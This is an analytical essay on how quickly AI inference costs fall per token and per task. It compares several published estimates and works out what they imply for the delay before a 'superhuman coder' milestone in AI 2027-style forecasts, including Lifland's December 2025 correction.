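If a new ability first costs more than a definition allows, the milestone is not reached until the cost falls to the limit. The delay depends on how far the cost has to fall and how fast it does. Published estimates of the rate range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because the studies measure different prices.

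### What the price studies measured

The largest estimates of how fast prices fall come from Epoch AI, which tracked the cheapest model able to reach a given score on one of six benchmarks. For each score, it fitted a trend to the prices of models that reached the score at a lower price per token than any earlier model. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model, Phi 4, beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for $0.12 per million tokens. On the fitted trend, the price of reaching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold each year.

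Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50-fold. Using only data from January 2024 onwards raised the median to 200-fold. The most extreme trends cover short periods. The one near 900-fold, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models, the fewest Epoch AI would accept, all released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, and the yearly figure is what the fall would have been if the same pace had continued for a full year.

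Gundlach and colleagues instead priced whole benchmark runs by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. They give three reasons for finding a slower trend than Epoch AI: newer models use more tokens, their own data start later, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

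Epoch AI has since moved towards their view. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's argument about rising costs, puts the fall in costs at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI concedes in a footnote that the older study isn't ideal evidence, because it left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold a year. That matches a figure from Emberson and Roodman, who measured the cost of completing tasks since 2023 across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

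Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell far more slowly. Zhu estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks, then calculated how list prices per token changed at a constant level of capability. These prices fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

This index averages over every model on sale, whereas the other studies follow the cheapest or most efficient ones. That explains only part of the difference. The lowest price fell 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 57% a year among those above the 75th percentile. But for 56 models with usage records from 2025, prices fell about 7-fold a year, or 21-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the most-used models.

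The estimated decline also depends on which months are included. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting the period one month later lowers the yearly decline from 40% to 35%. Adding August 2026 raises it to 52%, but Zhu excludes that month because its prices come from a different kind of source.

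Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against the faster trends, because Zhu applied a single set of token counts from mid-2026 to earlier months too, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

### Why the price of a token and the price of a task diverge

If the price per token halves but a new model uses four times as many tokens per attempt at the same success rate, a finished task costs twice as much.

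The cost of a result can also fall while the price per token rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. According to Epoch AI, the cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much. An index of token prices would therefore show GPT-5.2 as the more expensive model. At the same pace, the cost of the result would fall fivefold over a full year.

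Meanwhile, the cost of getting the best available result has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending.

The cost of matching last year's best result can fall even while this year's best result costs more than last year's did. The rising cost of frontier results affects how much a new ability costs when it first appears. How fast the cost of that ability then falls determines how long a cost condition delays the milestone.

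### Calculating the delay

If costs fall by the same factor every year, the delay is:

*delay in years = log(required reduction) ÷ log(yearly reduction)*

| Yearly reduction | 10-fold reduction needed | 30-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Zhu, per token) | 4.5 years | 6.7 years | 9 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI, 2026) | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
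| 50-fold | 7 months | 10 months | 1.2 years |
| 200-fold | 5 months | 8 months | 10 months |

If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the AI from the opening case, which costs 100 times an engineer's pay, would cost the same as the engineer in two to three years. A starting cost ten times higher would add a year or so to the delay. A cost condition adds no delay if the AI already costs less than a person when it first gains the ability, as generally seems to be true of agents on METR's software tasks.

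To qualify as a superhuman coder (SC), an AI must be much cheaper than a human engineer. For the company with 1,000 engineers and $30 billion of compute, the SC's implied price was 1/144 of an engineer's. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, an AI that starts at human cost would need 2.2 to 3.1 years to reach that price.

A growing compute budget shortens that wait, because the price allowed for an SC rises with the budget. If the budget grew fourfold a year, as Dean projects between 2026 and 2027, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 to 40 each year and disappear in 1.3 to 1.7 years.

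The formula describes a smooth decline, but Zhu found that the list prices of models already on sale fell only 7% a year, so nearly all the savings came from switching to a new model. A company waiting for an ability to become affordable would probably see its price change little for months and then drop sharply.

### AI 2027's cost-and-speed gap

One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two forecasting methods starts from an AI that does very well on RE-Bench and adds up the gaps that remain before an SC. For most of these gaps, the AI has to complete harder kinds of project at human cost and speed. The cost-and-speed gap is the time it then takes to get from there to 30 times as many agents as engineers, each working 30 times faster. Lifland, Jurkovic and two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated it separately:

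| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 months | 1 to 48 months |
| Jurkovic | 6 months | 1 to 36 months |
| FutureSearch | 13.5 months | 4.5 to 36 months |

Lifland began with Epoch AI's median rates of cost decline, 50-fold and 200-fold a year. He thought the true rate could be higher, because those figures exclude savings from using fewer tokens and because costs should fall fastest just after an ability appears. On RE-Bench, the cost of a given score had dropped about tenfold in the four months between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rate of 1,000-fold a year. He considered that drop unusually large and discounted it.

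Lifland settled on costs falling 10-fold to 10,000-fold a year, so a 30-fold reduction would take 0.35 to 1.5 years. He then widened this time range twice, ending at 0.1 to 4 years, partly because agents might get cheaper without getting much faster. The model assumes a lognormal distribution, so the median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. It uses ends of 1 and 48 months, which give a median of 6.9 months. Lifland's lower end of 0.1 years is 1.2 months, which would have given a median of 7.6 months.

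Jurkovic broadly agreed with him but thought the first AIs able to do an SC's work would be "prohibitively expensive", needing a 10- to 100-fold cost reduction just to cost less than an engineer. Two of Jurkovic's comparisons suggested that costs fall tenfold each year. In one, DeepSeek R1 matched an older Claude model for about a third of the cost after half a year. At that rate, a 30-fold reduction takes 18 months, three times Jurkovic's median. The median may be shorter because Jurkovic also raises the possibility that developers never let running costs rise far above human pay, so that the first capable model is cheap from the start.

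FutureSearch considered several cases. If agents only had to become 30 times cheaper, that would take about 10.5 months with costs falling 50-fold a year. If cost and speed each required a separate 30-fold improvement, the combined 900-fold improvement would take about three years at 10-fold a year. If agents were already five times faster than people, the remaining 180-fold improvement would take about 27 months at that rate (FutureSearch gives 29). The median of 13.5 months is close to the most favourable case.

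Lifland and Jurkovic's other method extrapolates METR's time horizon. Its adjustment for cost and speed is only 4 months, with an interval from 0.5 to 30 months. They shortened the adjustment because the AIs in METR's tests were already cheaper and faster than people.

### Cheaper does not mean faster

Most of the evidence behind these estimates concerns price, but a superhuman coder also has to be fast. Phi 4 was about 300 times cheaper per token than GPT-4 at the same level on GPQA Diamond, but it generated tokens only about 3.5 times faster. By that pattern, a 30-fold fall in price comes with only a twofold gain in speed.

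Small models are cheap mainly because they need less hardware per token, and providers can use the savings to serve more customers instead of speeding up each copy. Using fewer tokens per task, however, makes an agent both cheaper and faster. In Lifland's RE-Bench comparison, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same list prices as the older one and wrote slightly slower, at 58 tokens a second instead of 66. Its advantage came from needing about a tenth as many tokens for the same score.

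Lifland noticed this difference in April 2025 but still reasoned about speed and cost, so he missed that making each agent 30 times faster doesn't let the company afford more of them.

### The December 2025 correction

In his correction, Lifland calculates how long the company's AI labour takes to grow 27,000-fold, squaring any gain in speed. He does the calculation once with the RE-Bench trend and once with Epoch AI's trend.

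| | RE-Bench trend | Epoch AI trend |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | Unchanged | 30 times lower |
| Tokens per second for each copy | Unchanged | 2 times higher |
| Tokens per task | 10 times fewer | Unchanged |
| Number of copies on the same budget | Unchanged | 15 times higher |
| Task speed | 10 times higher | 2 times higher |
| Gain in labour | 10² = 100 | 15 × 2² = 60 |
| Time this gain takes | 4 months | 9 months |
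| Gain in labour per year | 100³ = 1,000,000 | 60^(12/9) ≈ 235 |
| Time to reach 27,000 | 0.74 years | 1.87 years |

The number of copies in the second column rises 15-fold rather than 30-fold because each copy writes twice as many tokens a second, which uses up half of the saving. The last row is the logarithm of 27,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain.

The corrected figures are about 9 and 22 months, compared with Lifland's original median of 6.9 months. Both fall inside his original interval, and their geometric mean of 14 months is close to FutureSearch's median. The 9-month figure depends entirely on the jump between two Claude models, which Lifland had called unusually large.

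Neither calculation ends with an SC as defined. On the RE-Bench trend, the company would have the same number of agents as at the start, each working 164 times faster. On the Epoch AI trend, it would have about 850 times as many agents, each only 5.6 times faster. If speed kept doubling every nine months, a 30-fold gain in speed would take 3.7 years.

As in Dean's example, a company could slow down very fast agents to run many more of them. Speeding up many slow agents is harder, because chips have a maximum speed and some tasks don't split into parallel parts.

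The correction keeps the cost trends that Lifland used in April 2025, but later studies suggest that costs fall more slowly. Suppose the cost of a task falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If the whole saving comes from cheaper tokens, with no gain in speed, labour grows 5- to 10-fold a year and takes 4.4 to 6.3 years to reach 27,000. If the saving comes from using fewer tokens, labour grows 25- to 100-fold a year and reaches 27,000 in 2.2 to 3.2 years. The delay therefore depends on how agents get cheaper almost as much as on how quickly they do.

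These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they are based on a company that starts with one agent per engineer and has a fixed amount of compute. At human cost, the company in the earlier example could already afford 6.25 agents per engineer, which would shorten each delay by nearly a fifth. A growing compute budget would shorten the delays further.

### Will costs keep falling at this rate?

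Chip scarcity is the most immediate threat to the trend. Epoch AI expects that if demand for chips keeps outgrowing supply, tokens from large models will become more expensive and ordinary users will move to smaller models. Moderate scarcity would lengthen the delay only slightly. If chip prices rose 30% a year, the cost of a task would fall 7.7-fold a year instead of tenfold, and a 30-fold reduction would take two months longer. Chip prices would have to double every year to lengthen the delay from 1.5 years to 2.1. The flat prices that Zhu found in early 2026 coincided with a chip shortage, but Zhu doesn't test whether the shortage caused them.

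Some of the past decline in prices may have come from sellers accepting lower profits, which they can't do indefinitely. Anthropic earns $6.85 in revenue for every dollar it spends on serving customers, which suggests there is room for a large price cut. If competition forced its prices down to that cost, customers' costs would fall as much as they would in ten months at a 10-fold annual decline, but Anthropic would pay no less to run its own agents.

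Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking at models that anyone can download and run, because competition leaves little room for a markup. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold reduction would take 3.1 years from better algorithms alone. A company deciding how to use the chips it already owns should probably plan with a rate closer to threefold a year than to the rate at which market prices fall.

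Benchmarks may also exaggerate how well cheap models replace expensive ones. Developers often make a small model by training it to imitate a larger one, and Epoch AI notes that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. Epoch also expects that models below some minimum size can't be good general agents, however well developers train them.

Six of the nine main benchmarks that Zhu could test showed signs consistent with their questions having leaked into training data. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated yearly price decline from 40% to 29% under Zhu's preferred method and from 59% to 32% under another. An SC would have to handle every field that a company's researchers work in, so a cheap model that matched the original only on popular tests wouldn't qualify.

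Evidence that costs fall faster for harder tasks suggests a shorter delay. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. This fits Lifland's expectation that costs fall fastest soon after an ability appears, when nobody has yet tried to make it cheap. If research coding follows the same pattern, the first 30-fold reduction might take about a year.

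AI could also make its own costs fall faster. If algorithms normally cut costs threefold a year and AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, costs fall ninefold a year and a 30-fold reduction takes about 1.5 years. If AI makes algorithmic progress five times faster, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect of an SC, the same reduction takes a little over seven months.

But the company doesn't have an SC yet. Its best AI can't provide the full fivefold speed-up while it is too expensive to run in large numbers. The company could still use a few expensive agents to make models cheaper to run, and older, cheaper AIs for everything else. How much that would help probably depends on whether efficiency research needs a lot of labour or only a few very good ideas.

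Lifland and Jurkovic's model includes this kind of acceleration. It measures every gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, then shortens the gaps as AI speeds up research. They assume that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from compute, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would double the overall pace and turn a 14-month gap into seven calendar months. A bug in the code exaggerated the effect. The model should have used a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point between 1.1 and 8.5, but it used 3.06. The error changed the median SC date by about nine months, more than Lifland's median estimate for cost and speed.

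### What would confirm or refute a short delay

A 30-fold cost reduction takes less than a year only if costs fall more than 30-fold a year. The overall estimates based on completed tasks or whole benchmark runs are all well below that, at 5-fold to 13-fold a year. A delay of six or seven months is therefore possible only if the ability is already fairly cheap when it first appears, so that a smaller reduction is enough, or if AI itself greatly speeds up the fall in costs.

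The best test would follow one difficult ability over time. When a model first completes half of the month-long research projects it attempts, evaluators could record the cost per success. Every few months, they could then find the cheapest model that does equally well on new projects of the same kind, which developers couldn't have trained on. If the cost per success fell 30-fold within a year, a short delay would look realistic. If it was still more than a fifth of the original after a year, a 30-fold reduction would probably take more than two years.

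Evaluators should also report price per token, tokens per task and task speed separately. An ability that became 30 times cheaper but no faster would satisfy most cost-parity definitions, yet the company would still be far from having an SC. AI companies could add chip-hours per finished task, which would show whether costs were falling because of better technology or because of lower profit margins and cheaper chips.
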